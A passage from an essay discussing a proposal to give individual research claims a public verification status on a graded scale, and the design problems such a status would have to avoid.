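Most claims will remain unchecked under any of these rules. *The Verification Bottleneck* therefore proposes giving each claim a published status based on how thoroughly anyone has verified it, with explicit conditions for changing that status. One possible scale would run from "unexamined" through "passed automatic checks" and "read by an expert" to "independently reproduced". A claim would move up when it passed the next check and down if it failed a later one. Fewer claims would reach each higher level because each takes more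 work than the last.

This resembles the four levels that Kallel and El Louadi suggest for proofs, but it would cover claims that no program can settle. It also makes checks reusable. You's model assumes that everyone can see every verification result, and a public status is one way to arrange that.

The status has to belong to a single claim rather than a whole document, or an author could get an expert to confirm three trivial statements and display the resulting status above a hundred untested ones. The status also has to lapse when someone edits the claim or replaces the data behind it. If 99% of claims are at the bottom level, their status won't help readers choose among them, and some readers will mistake "passed automatic checks" for an endorsement. Publishing an error rate for each level, estimated from a random sample of its claims, would make that mistake less likely.
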